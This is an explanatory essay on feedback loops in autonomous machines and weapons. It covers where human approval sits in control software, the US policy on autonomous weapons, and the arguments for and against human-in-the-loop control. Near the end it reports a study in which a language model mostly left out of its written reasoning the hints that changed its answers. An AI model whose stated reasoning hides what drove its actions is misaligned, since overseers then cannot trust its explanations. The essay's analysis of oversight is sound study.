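# Sense-think-act loops in autonomous systems and the case against human-in-the-loop control

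## What is a closed loop, and where can a human stand in it?

A sense-think-act loop is a repeating cycle in which a machine takes measurements, chooses an action, carries it out and measures the result. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and missile defences run some version of it. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?*, an introduction to the subject for US defence work, describes sensing as turning physical events into data, thinking as using the data to work out what is happening and what to do about it, and acting as the step that restarts the cycle.

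People can have different roles in such a cycle. Under human-in-the-loop control, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. Legislators, companies and military officers often present this approval as the main safeguard on a dangerous machine. Critics reply that requiring it slows the machine without making it safer. The dispute is sharpest over weapons, because firing late and firing by mistake can both kill people. It is also confused, because "loop" and "closed loop" each have more than one meaning, and people on opposite sides often use them differently.

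### Open and closed loops

A toaster runs in open loop. Someone sets a timer, and the element heats until the time is up, with nothing checking the colour of the bread. If the timer is set too long, the toast burns. Portland State University uses this example in its teaching slides and points out that adding a colour sensor and a mechanism to correct the timer would make the toaster more expensive.

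A thermostat works in a closed loop. It measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen (the set point), and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. The heating changes the room's temperature, the thermostat measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Åström and Murray (2006) give this account in their university textbook *Feedback Systems*, but admit that it is a bit too simple. Heat takes time to arrive and the sensor takes time to register it, so a thermostat that kept heating until the sensor read the set point would overshoot. A good one switches the heater off early. Feedback lets a machine cope with disturbances that nobody predicted, but if its designers apply it badly, it can make the machine swing back and forth or go out of control.

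A small drone hovering in a breeze does the same job with more parts. PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. According to its *Position Mode (Multicopter)*, when the pilot lets go of the sticks, the drone brakes, levels itself and holds its position against the wind.

Sensing comes first. Most of the motion sensors take a thousand readings a second, and their software passes on combined results 250 times a second. PX4's estimator program merges the sensor data into a best guess of the drone's position, speed and direction of tilt.

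Thinking, at this level, is mostly subtraction and multiplication. The position controller compares the estimated position with the one it has to hold, and requests a velocity in proportion to the gap:

requested velocity = gain × (chosen position − estimated position)

If the gain is 1 per second and a gust pushes the drone two metres east, the controller sets a target velocity of two metres per second west. When half a metre remains, the target is half a metre per second. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show further controllers nested inside this one. They convert velocity errors into a thrust and a tilt, tilt errors into a rate of rotation, and errors in that rate into a turning force.

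In the act step, the mixer translates the resulting force commands into a command for each motor. The drone leans into the wind and moves, and the sensors measure the movement.

If satellite positioning drops out, the position estimate becomes unreliable and this loop can no longer close. Depending on its settings, the autopilot then switches to holding altitude only, hands over to manual control, lands, or ends the flight. The dispute over human control concerns higher-level decisions, such as where the drone should go and whether it should attack something there. Nobody proposes that a person should approve corrections that arrive every few milliseconds.

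### Two meanings of "closed"

In control engineering, a loop is closed when the next action depends on the measured results of the last one, whether a person or a machine chooses that action. A driver who watches the road and corrects the steering closes a loop, and Portland State University classifies steering as both closed-loop control and manual control.

In military writing, a "closed loop" is often a cycle with no human step. The two uses of the term have long appeared together. Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NASA, sorted control systems into "closed-loop systems without a human in the loop" and systems that contain one. Pedelty also described how engineers get from a system with a human to one without. They build a system that works with a human in it, find out what the human does, and design machinery to do the same. If the machinery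 is precise and reliable enough, they can remove the human. On this account, removing the human is the last stage of the engineering, and a reader could easily take "closed" to mean "with nobody in it". Sandia's phrase for the sense-think-act cycle, a "closed, continuous loop", could have either meaning.

A remotely piloted drone has a closed loop in the engineering sense but not in the military sense. The pilot watches the video, moves the stick and sees the drone respond, so there is continuous feedback, but the cycle passes through a person. The toaster's loop is closed only in the military sense, because once someone has pressed the lever, it runs with no human step and no feedback.

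The difference matters to the argument because the advantages of feedback are easy to mistake for advantages of removing the person. A machine can correct its errors only if it measures its results, but showing that a loop corrects errors better without a person in it takes separate evidence.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish three positions. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), takes its definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. Its software has an approval gate, where it stops until a person says yes. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. It makes sense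 to include here the cases in which a person is present but has no time to step in. The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. An engagement has six steps: finding an object, identifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to fire, firing, and checking the result. Officers call this the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. A 2021 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, traces how the US military automated these steps piece by piece until some weapons could perform the whole sequence.

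Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly. The sensors track an incoming missile, and the operator judges that it is a threat and orders the gun to fire. If the operator freezes or looks away, the gun doesn't fire and the missile keeps coming. Requiring human approval therefore helps prevent wrongful shots, but it doesn't protect the crew when the operator fails to order a shot they need.

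When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) describes how the gun then searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no operator input. An operator who stays at the console, with the means and the time to halt the gun, is on the loop. If that operator does nothing, the gun fires. If the object is a friendly aircraft, somebody has to notice and halt the gun before it fires.

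A human can be out of the loop without a third setting on the gun. In automatic mode, the gun fires regardless of what the operator wants if the missile comes in so fast that the engagement ends before the operator understands it, or if the operator has walked away from the console. A crew can therefore go from supervising the weapon to merely being near it between one engagement and the next, without touching a switch.

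DiNapoli finds the same slide in C-RAM, the US Army's defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing a button near the limit of human reaction time. Human Rights Watch has argued that supervision this limited should count as "out of the loop". Other weapons are built to work with no operator in contact at all. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible.

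### Which loop?

Horowitz argues that human judgement is still involved when the Phalanx runs in automatic mode, because a commander authorised its use and an operator switched it on. Whether that counts as a human in the loop depends on whether the loop includes these earlier decisions.

The British training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, produced with the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, uses the AMRAAM as its worked example. The AMRAAM is a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept. The same shot has a human in the loop if the loop is drawn around the decision to launch, but not if it is drawn around the homing, which is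 a closed loop in both senses of the word.

The same problem arises with cars. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car down when it gets close to the one ahead. If the loop covers all of driving, including steering, the driver is in it. If it covers only speed and following distance, the driver is supervising, which puts them on the loop. People also disagree widely about what counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli quotes James Baker, who wrote a book on AI and national security, as saying that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The same weapon can therefore count as having a human in the loop or not, so the term cannot settle whether the weapon is acceptable.

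Adding positions doesn't help much. The British card lists three more (over, beside and after the loop), but its makers still warn that any such label is ambiguous until somebody specifies the loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a better account, in which control exists at several levels and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. A pilot who cannot recall a missile has lost control of that missile but may still decide whether to launch another, and a commander may still decide whether the patrol continues. A usable description of a weapon therefore names the action at issue and the last moment when a person can prevent it.

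Horowitz and DiNapoli would both drop the loop vocabulary for weapons, but they would replace it with different terms. Horowitz objects that it suggests continuous human oversight of each weapon, which ordinary guided missiles have never had, and that it leads officials to cite a human-in-the-loop rule that US policy does not contain. He would refer instead to human judgement and responsibility for the use of force. DiNapoli objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human must know or do, so somebody who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on would count as a human in the loop. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which people keep enough understanding of a weapon's use of force and enough influence over it. Horowitz notes that Washington has consistently opposed that phrase on the ground that it implies a level of supervision many existing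 weapons don't meet.

### Does the metaphor fit?

A more radical complaint is that many of the systems people now describe this way have no loop for anybody to be in. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) starts from the robotics of earlier decades, when information flowed from a machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions flowed back to its actuators, the motors and other parts that move it. Engineers could extend that circuit to pass through a human operator before it returned to the machine, so the operator was literally in the loop.

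Decision systems, such as software that helps to triage patients, have no such path, because they take in information from many places and do not routinely send the decision back to each of them. Wilson and colleagues think people still apply the loop metaphor to these systems because it borrows from a different idiom. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means sharing information with them without expecting them to act on it. In a control loop, action is the default. Calling the reviewer of an automated decision a "human in the loop" therefore makes someone who is only kept informed sound like someone who is expected to act. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing, because it presents a system as favorably as possible and omits its failings.

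They also see a legal incentive for it. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that can point to a person somewhere in the process may have fewer obligations to the people affected. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argued in 2022 that such oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk responsibility for the harm.

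The point about return paths seems right, but whether the results of a decision return to the system depends on how people build and run it. A bank that retrains its lending software on who repaid has made a slow loop. Wilson and colleagues allow for something like this in systems that learn from human feedback, but they add that learning loops are not designed for oversight, which a human in the loop is supposed to provide.

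The critique also applies to weapons. The Phalanx is a true loop because it fires, checks whether it has killed the target, and fires again if necessary. Software that combines satellite pictures and intercepted signals to recommend a target to an officer looks much more like the triage program. The officer may be able to refuse, but describing the officer as "in the loop" reveals very little about what they can see or whether anyone ever learns that the recommendation was wrong.

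### The case in five claims

The argument against requiring a person's approval is really several arguments, and they differ in what they would rule out.

1. People are too slow. Some engagements finish before a person can read the screen. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command that defends North American airspace, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on it, so as to decide "at the speed of relevance". By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was still possible. DiNapoli quotes both. Taken alone, this claim tells against the approval gate and leaves room for a supervisor, provided the supervisor can still act in time.

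2. Links fail. A distant operator can approve only what the radio link delivers. Horowitz cites the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems, and the prospect of fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A veto needs a working link as much as an approval does, so this claim reaches human-on-the-loop control too.

3. Operators are too few. The automatic mode of the Phalanx exists because missiles can outnumber what one person can track. Each decision might be slow enough for a human being and the queue would still defeat them. More staff would answer this in some settings. On a ship under attack, or for one pilot directing several uncrewed aircraft, there may be nobody to add.

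4. People supervise badly. Give them time, a good link and a manageable load, and they may still accept what the machine proposes without enough checking, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the central question is whether the people who work with military AI can exercise appropriate judgement at all. If they can't, supervisors on the loop are in as much trouble as approvers in it, and perhaps more, since nothing obliges a supervisor to respond.

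5. Nominal approval gives only the look of accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* opens with an invented scene on a destroyer. A targeting system reports 94 percent confidence that an attack craft is closing on the fleet. The officer on watch has time to read the number and no time to ask what the other six percent contains. She authorises the strike, and the system logs her approval. The log now names a responsible person, though she had no real chance to judge. One can accept every word of this and conclude that she needed more time and better information, which is roughly where DiNapoli ends up. Anyone who concludes instead that the gate should go has to show that no workable redesign would have made her approval real.

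## How is a sense-think-act system built?

An approval gate takes only a few lines of software. An autonomous vehicle runs many loops at once, some thousands of times faster than others, so what the gate delays depends on where an engineer puts it. Roboticists adopted multiple loops after trying simpler designs.

### Sense, plan, act

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built and ran a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey. It carried a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. A radio link connected it to a computer too big for it to carry. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which explain how the robot worked.

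The software kept a model of the world, which began as 170 statements in formal logic recording facts such as which room each box was in and which doors were clear. A planning program called STRIPS used this model. For each action the robot could take, STRIPS had lists of the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the facts the action would make true, and the facts it would cancel. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be beside it and the door had to be unblocked, and the action left the robot in the next room. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that led from the current state to the goal, with each action's conditions met before it began. When the researchers typed an order to block a certain door with box 2, the plan had five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place.

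In the sense-plan-act design, the machine builds a model of the world, makes a plan from the model, and carries out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this goes wrong. Planning takes time, so the world may change before the plan is ready. And if a step has an unexpected result, the robot still carries out the next step, even though it no longer suits the situation. Gat called the outcome "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop. Both faults occur because the machine's model no longer matches the world.

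SRI's researchers knew about this problem. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot has to monitor its plan if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Shakey did this with a second program, PLANEX, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe alongside STRIPS. After each action, PLANEX looked for the latest step in the plan whose conditions now held, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by luck. For one experiment, the researchers planned to put a box in front of a door on Shakey's route. The vision software would find the box and add it to the model, and PLANEX would adapt the same general plan to a detour through another room. Nilsson reports that the team later ran and filmed the experiments.

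Shakey checked its plan only between actions, and it had nothing to carry out while STRIPS searched for a new one. That was tolerable in a building where boxes stayed put unless a researcher moved them.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks of MIT removed the planner from the path between sensors and motors. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a stack of simple behaviours, each connected to the sensors and able to influence the motors. The bottom layer avoids contact with objects, the second makes the robot wander, and the third picks distant places and heads for them. Engineers finish and debug each layer before adding the next.

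In the bottom layer, one module treats every obstacle that the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, another module turns the robot and drives it in the direction of the combined force. A separate module stops the robot if something is directly ahead. The wandering layer above produces a new heading about every ten seconds. Its messages replace the lower layer's messages for a set time, which is called suppression. If the upper layer sends nothing more in that time, the lower layer's output goes through again, and the robot still avoids obstacles.

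The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Two people walking together could herd it through doorways.

A machine like this stores little description of its surroundings that could go out of date, but it also has little memory. A sonar pulse can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the robot stops detecting the wall. A robot that remembered the wall would stay clear of it, while a purely reactive one may drive into it. The layers were also hard to extend, because upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. According to Gat, there is no record of the most ambitious robot of this type, a soda-can collector called Herbert, ever completing its whole task flawlessly.

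Reactive control needs very little intelligence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the example of a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it falls within a certain range. The mine senses and acts with no person in between, and it has no model of what is standing on it.

### Reflexes, a sequencer and a planner

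Around 1990, at least three groups more or less independently settled on a compromise with three parts that run at the same time. Gat calls them the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

The controller contains the reflexes, such as following a wall or stopping short of an obstacle. Each pass through its code must take a short, predictable time, and the controller should store almost nothing. The sequencer chooses which reflex to run and when to change it. It keeps a record of what has happened but runs no long searches. The deliberator runs slow computations, such as planning a route, and the robot may switch reflexes several times before one finishes. Gat sorts software into the three parts by whether it keeps no memory, keeps a record of the past or predicts the future.

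Gat's robot Alfred used this design at a 1993 contest, where it had to find its position in a maze and deliver coffee. The controller constantly ran one safety routine, which backed Alfred away after a collision, stopped it for a close obstacle, slowed it for a more distant one, and otherwise sped it up gradually. The sequencer made Alfred find and follow a wall, and kept a list of the turns. The deliberator compared the list with a map until only one position fitted, then planned the route. Alfred was the only robot to finish, though somebody had to tell it when a coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for them.

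"Fast" and "slow" here are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Gat thought a fast enough planner could sit in the controller, but found in 1998 that nobody could build one for realistic settings. Faster computers have since made this possible for short stretches of motion. Many modern vehicles use model predictive control, which replans the next second or two of movement many times a second.

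### 4D/RCS and its clocks

The US Army wanted a design that could extend from a single motor to a whole force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had worked with the Army Research Laboratory on unmanned vehicles since the early 1990s. Albus and Barbera, in *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development*, recall that one early product let a vehicle retrace a path a person had driven by remote control. The later, much larger product was 4D/RCS, a blueprint for the software of military unmanned vehicles.

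*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes a hierarchy of feedback loops modelled on the military chain of command. Each level processes sensor data, keeps its own model of the world, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of possible plans, and issues commands to the level below. If a unit is ordered to watch a ridge, one level assigns each vehicle a position, the next plans a vehicle's route there, a lower one finds a path around a fallen tree, and the lowest sets the force on the steering. Reports travel upwards, so if a vehicle cannot get past the tree, a higher level can plan a new route.

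The blueprint covers activities that last from milliseconds to months. Each level looks roughly ten times further ahead than the one below and makes a new plan after about a tenth of the time it looks ahead. For a ground vehicle, that gives approximately these figures:

| Job | What the level settles | Looks ahead | Replans about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Force on each actuator | 0.05 seconds | 5 milliseconds |
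| Stabilisation | Steering and speed | 0.5 seconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Navigation | A path clear of obstacles | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Navigation | The vehicle's next task and route | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Mission planning | Movements of a few vehicles together | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

The hovering drone's motor corrections belong in the top row. A person who needs ten seconds to answer could approve every new plan in the bottom row without causing a delay, but would be two plans behind in the row above it.

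Decisions to use force don't always fall in the slow rows. They concern purpose, which belongs to mission planning, but the time available to make them depends on the surroundings. When a missile is closing on a ship, the crew has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire, even though it is a high-level decision.

Albus and colleagues allow for everything from operations performed entirely by soldiers to full autonomy under human supervision. But Kaminka writes in lecture notes on robot control that the operator interface in this family of designs is "not clearly specified".

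### Boyd's cycle is something else

Military writers often describe this process with a different loop, observe-orient-decide-act. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed it in briefings from the 1970s onwards, drawing on air combat in the Korean War. A pilot sees the opponent's aircraft, makes sense of what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. The pilot who gets through the cycle faster changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change. Boyd wanted to leave an enemy with an out-of-date picture of the world, the same problem Gat blamed for robots' failures.

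Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop resembles sense-think-act, and Sandia National Laboratories puts "orient" and "decide" inside the "think" step, but Boyd was describing people in a contest. He included culture, training and experience in orientation, and in the later diagrams orientation could guide action directly, without a separate decision. The sense-think-act cycle doesn't specify what data passes between the stages, what the system stores or how often anything runs, so two engineers could follow it faithfully and build quite different machines.

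Boyd's cycle gives a reason to care about speed only when there is an opponent who reacts. Anyone who cites Boyd to argue for removing an approval gate therefore has to show that the gate is in the loop that decides the contest. Saving five seconds on a route plan gives no advantage if the delay that matters is in identifying the target.

### The gate in code

Here is one cycle with a blocking approval gate:

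```
repeat:
    scene  = sense()
    action = choose(scene)
    answer = wait_for_answer(action)    # no time limit
    if answer is "yes":
        do(action)
```

If no answer comes, this program waits indefinitely, without acting or reading its sensors again. Whether the whole machine freezes depends on how the software is layered. If the reflexes run as a separate process, as in Gat's design, a drone can keep hovering while it waits for permission to do something else. If everything runs in one loop, the drone stops correcting for the wind.

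A late "yes" is a subtler problem, because the program then acts on an old scene. If the answer takes twenty seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres a second has travelled 300 metres in that time. An approval gate that doesn't account for this delay has the same fault as sense-plan-act, except that the delay comes from a person's thinking instead of the planner's. The remedy, which PLANEX used, is to sense again after the answer and go ahead only if the conditions for the action still hold.

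A veto window reverses the default:

```
repeat:
    scene  = sense()
    action = choose(scene)
    show(action)
    veto   = wait_for_veto(10 seconds)
    if there is no veto:
        do(action)
```

If no answer comes, the machine acts when the timer runs out. The program receives the same silence whether the supervisor agrees, is asleep, or sent a veto that was lost on a broken radio link. The machine acts on a picture that is at most about ten seconds old, but it must now wait the full ten seconds before every action unless the designer adds a button for early approval.

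With no gate, the program is shorter still:

```
repeat:
    scene  = sense()
    action = choose(scene)
    do(action)
```

A person's silence doesn't affect the loop, because no step in it checks for a response. A person may still have an off switch, and separate software may override the controller, but both operate from outside the loop.

Designers can also put a time limit on the blocking gate. If no one approves the proposal in time, the program drops it, senses again and makes a new one. The machine still doesn't act without approval, but it doesn't hang either. This avoids the problem behind much of the criticism of approval gates, which is that the machine waits indefinitely while its data goes stale. It doesn't help a crew that needed the machine to fire before an operator responded.

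### When there is nothing to read

All three programs rely on `choose` producing something a person can understand, such as "block this door with box 2". That was a safe assumption for most of the history of robotics, because programmers wrote the rules by hand. It is less safe with machine learning. As Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, the programmer no longer has to define the problem or the solution explicitly, because the machine extracts statistical patterns from examples. Engineers can train a neural network to turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. They call the result a learned policy, or end-to-end control when a single network does the whole job.

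Learned control works well enough to win races. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat champion human pilots in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, replacing the usual chain of controllers.

Other recent robots keep the layers but build them from neural networks. *Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, compares layered controllers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The robotics company Figure borrowed those names in February 2025 for Helix, which controls a humanoid robot. Its System 2 interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second, and its System 1 controls the upper body, updating 200 times a second. A version from January 2026 added a third network for balance, which runs a thousand times a second.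 This timing resembles that of 4D/RCS, but what passes between the layers is different. Helix's slow network sends the fast one a list of numbers whose meaning is specific to those two networks.

An engineer could put a gate at that point, but the person there would have nothing to assess. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment, published in 2014, that shows why a readable step is useful. Researchers altered a photograph of a lion too slightly for the eye to detect, and image-recognition software then labelled it a library. A person who saw the picture next to the word "library" would catch the mistake. If the same error happened inside a network that went directly from pixels to movement, there would be no label to check, and the first visible sign would be the robot doing something odd. Investigators would later have a record of the sensor inputs and the motor actions, but no stated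 reason connecting them.

A person can then approve the instruction ("clear the table") or stop the movement once it looks wrong, but cannot approve the choice the system makes in between.

Agents built on language models again use text for some of their intermediate steps. Coding agents read files, choose a command, run it and read the result, and many of them stop for permission before a command that changes something. This permission step is a blocking gate, so an agent left running overnight may still be waiting at its first question in the morning. In robotics, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses one model to write a plan in ordinary language, which a person can read and refuse, and another to turn each instruction into movement.

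But readable text does not always accurately describe what produced an action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Those were exam-style questions, and newer models may do better, but an approver who reads a machine's explanation faces the same uncertainty. A plan that the rest of the system must follow is safer to approve than a commentary that runs alongside it, because if the plan specifies the left-hand door and the robot goes right, anyone can see that something has failed.

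For weapons, this suggests keeping the choice of target as a separate, explicit output and using learned control for the flying. Engineers may lose some of the performance that comes from training everything together, but without a separate target output they have no useful place to put an approval gate.

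## How does the military technical literature draw the line?

Military documents rarely define autonomy by whether a system has an approval gate, even though such a gate sits at a definite place in the software. Some base the definition on how much of a decision the computer makes. Others base it on how hard the mission is, or on what an operator had already chosen when the weapon started up. The same gun can therefore be classed as autonomous in one document and only automated in another.

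### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report on undersea robots for the US Office of Naval Research. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a ship without a cable to its robot has to signal by sound, which travels about 1,500 metres a second in water. With the robot three kilometres down, the operator waits four seconds to see the result of any movement. Sheridan and Verplank wanted the robot's computer to handle quick corrections while a person set goals and watched. To compare ways of dividing the work, they listed ten levels of automation.

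The table applies their list to one task, in which an officer with an armed drone in the air wants to destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer works out the whole attack, and the computer only carries it out |
| 2 | The computer lists possible attacks |
| 3 | The computer lists attacks and suggests one, which the officer may ignore |
| 4 | The computer picks one attack, and the officer may or may not carry it out |
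| 5 | The computer picks an attack and carries it out if the officer approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an attack and tells the officer in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer attacks, then tells the officer |
| 8 | The computer attacks, and tells the officer only if asked |
| 9 | The computer attacks, and decides whether the officer should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to attack at all, and whether anyone should know |

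Levels 1 to 5 have a human in the loop, and at level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports afterwards.

Because the scale combines action and reporting, one system can fit two levels. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fits level 7 because it gives no notice before it fires, but it also fits level 6 because an operator at the console can still halt it. The scale also leaves out where the officer's information came from.

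Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with that second problem in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot. In the first, acquiring information, software might choose where to point the drone's camera. In the second, analysis, it labels a shape as a launcher and estimates where the truck will be in ten minutes. The third stage is the decision to attack with a particular missile at a particular moment, and the fourth is carrying out that decision.

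Suppose two units both work at level 5 in the decision stage, so nothing fires until an officer agrees. In one unit, a scout has watched a truck through binoculars and described it to the officer. In the other, software aimed the camera, labelled the shape and discarded the other pictures. Both officers can refuse, but the second can base a refusal only on what came from the machine. Under a rule that requires approval but does not cover the earlier stages, the two units would count as equally safe.

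Parasuraman and colleagues favoured heavy automation of the first two stages if the software was reliable. Where a wrong decision could have severe consequences, they wanted the computer only to suggest what to do. They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, such as the moment before a fighter aircraft hits the ground. Their work therefore supports both sides of the dispute, depending on how much time there is.

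### Scoring the machine or dividing the work

NIST, the agency behind the 4D/RCS blueprint, led a working group from 2003 on a different framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. The group defined autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act towards goals people have given it. It proposed scoring that ability on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the surroundings and the machine's independence from people.

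A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided would score lower than one that crosses a forest unaided, although both are equally independent. The score is useful to an army comparing robots to buy, but much less useful for understanding control. A landmine, for example, needs nobody's approval to explode, but it would score near the bottom because its mission is so simple.

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wanted to stop ranking machines by autonomy altogether. For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with an operator. The studies also implied that engineers could build a vehicle to work at one level for a whole mission, even though a drone may fly itself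 while a person decides whether it should fire.

The task force recommended that designers explicitly assign each mental task in a mission to the computer, a person or both. They should do this separately for the vehicle's operator, the section leader and the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. In the launcher strike, the computer might search and fly, the operator might identify the truck, and the commander might decide whether the strike is worth the risk to a nearby village. If people keep either of the last two jobs, the software needs a gate at that point.

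Designers should also look for side effects. Software tuned to expected situations is more precise in those situations but brittle in others, and the task force linked greater platform autonomy to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. But it also thought the armed forces were neglecting proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return after a lost link. It found that autonomous systems already in the field had bypassed formal testing because commanders needed them quickly.

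The task force wrote in its report that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". It was responding to military leaders who imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. Like James Baker's remark that a human is always in the loop in some manner, the claim is too broad to help much with the question of approval, since it covers even a commander who releases a drone and then loses contact with it.

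The US Air Force's chief scientists pursued the idea of collaboration in two volumes called *Autonomous Horizons*. In the first, from 2015, Mica Endsley proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task passes back and forth between person and machine as the mission changes. In the second, from 2019, a machine should also be able to act as a subordinate, a peer or even a supervisor. Such a system has no fixed place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The approval gate also becomes a setting that somebody can change mid-mission, so an investigator would need to know who could change it and when they did.

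Another test, used by Sandia National Laboratories, is whether the machine does something that normally takes human intelligence. Sandia's examples include analysing imagery, planning operations, manoeuvring vehicles and controlling fire. A program that labels photographs therefore meets this test even if it never controls a weapon. Sandia's definition also doesn't specify whether a person takes part in the "think" step. Parasuraman's stages are more informative here because they show whether the person helped with the analysis or only made the final decision.

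### Directive 3000.09

Regulators need categories to decide which weapons require permission, though designers can manage without them. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. This was four months after the board's report. The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

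The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

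The directive's phrase "specific groups" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If an operator orders a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the operator has chosen a category and the drone selects the target.

The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which referred to intervention by "a human operator". In 2023 the Pentagon shortened this to "an operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not allow a machine to fill that role. Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous does not depend on whether it uses artificial intelligence. A missile with a neural network in its seeker can still be semi-autonomous. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official saying that not all autonomous weapons will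 use artificial intelligence. For example, a gun can be autonomous while following rules written decades ago.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level and does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, US officials explained that "appropriate" was a flexible word and that the right level could differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Reviewers look for this judgment in the planning of an attack as well as in the use of the weapon, so it may come well before the shot. A commander who studies an area, finds no civilians there and releases an autonomous drone for one hour could satisfy the rule without approving any individual attack.

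The nearest thing to an approval gate is a rule that a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. The drone in this example could fire without further operator input during its hour and inside its area, but outside either limit it would have to stop or get that input.

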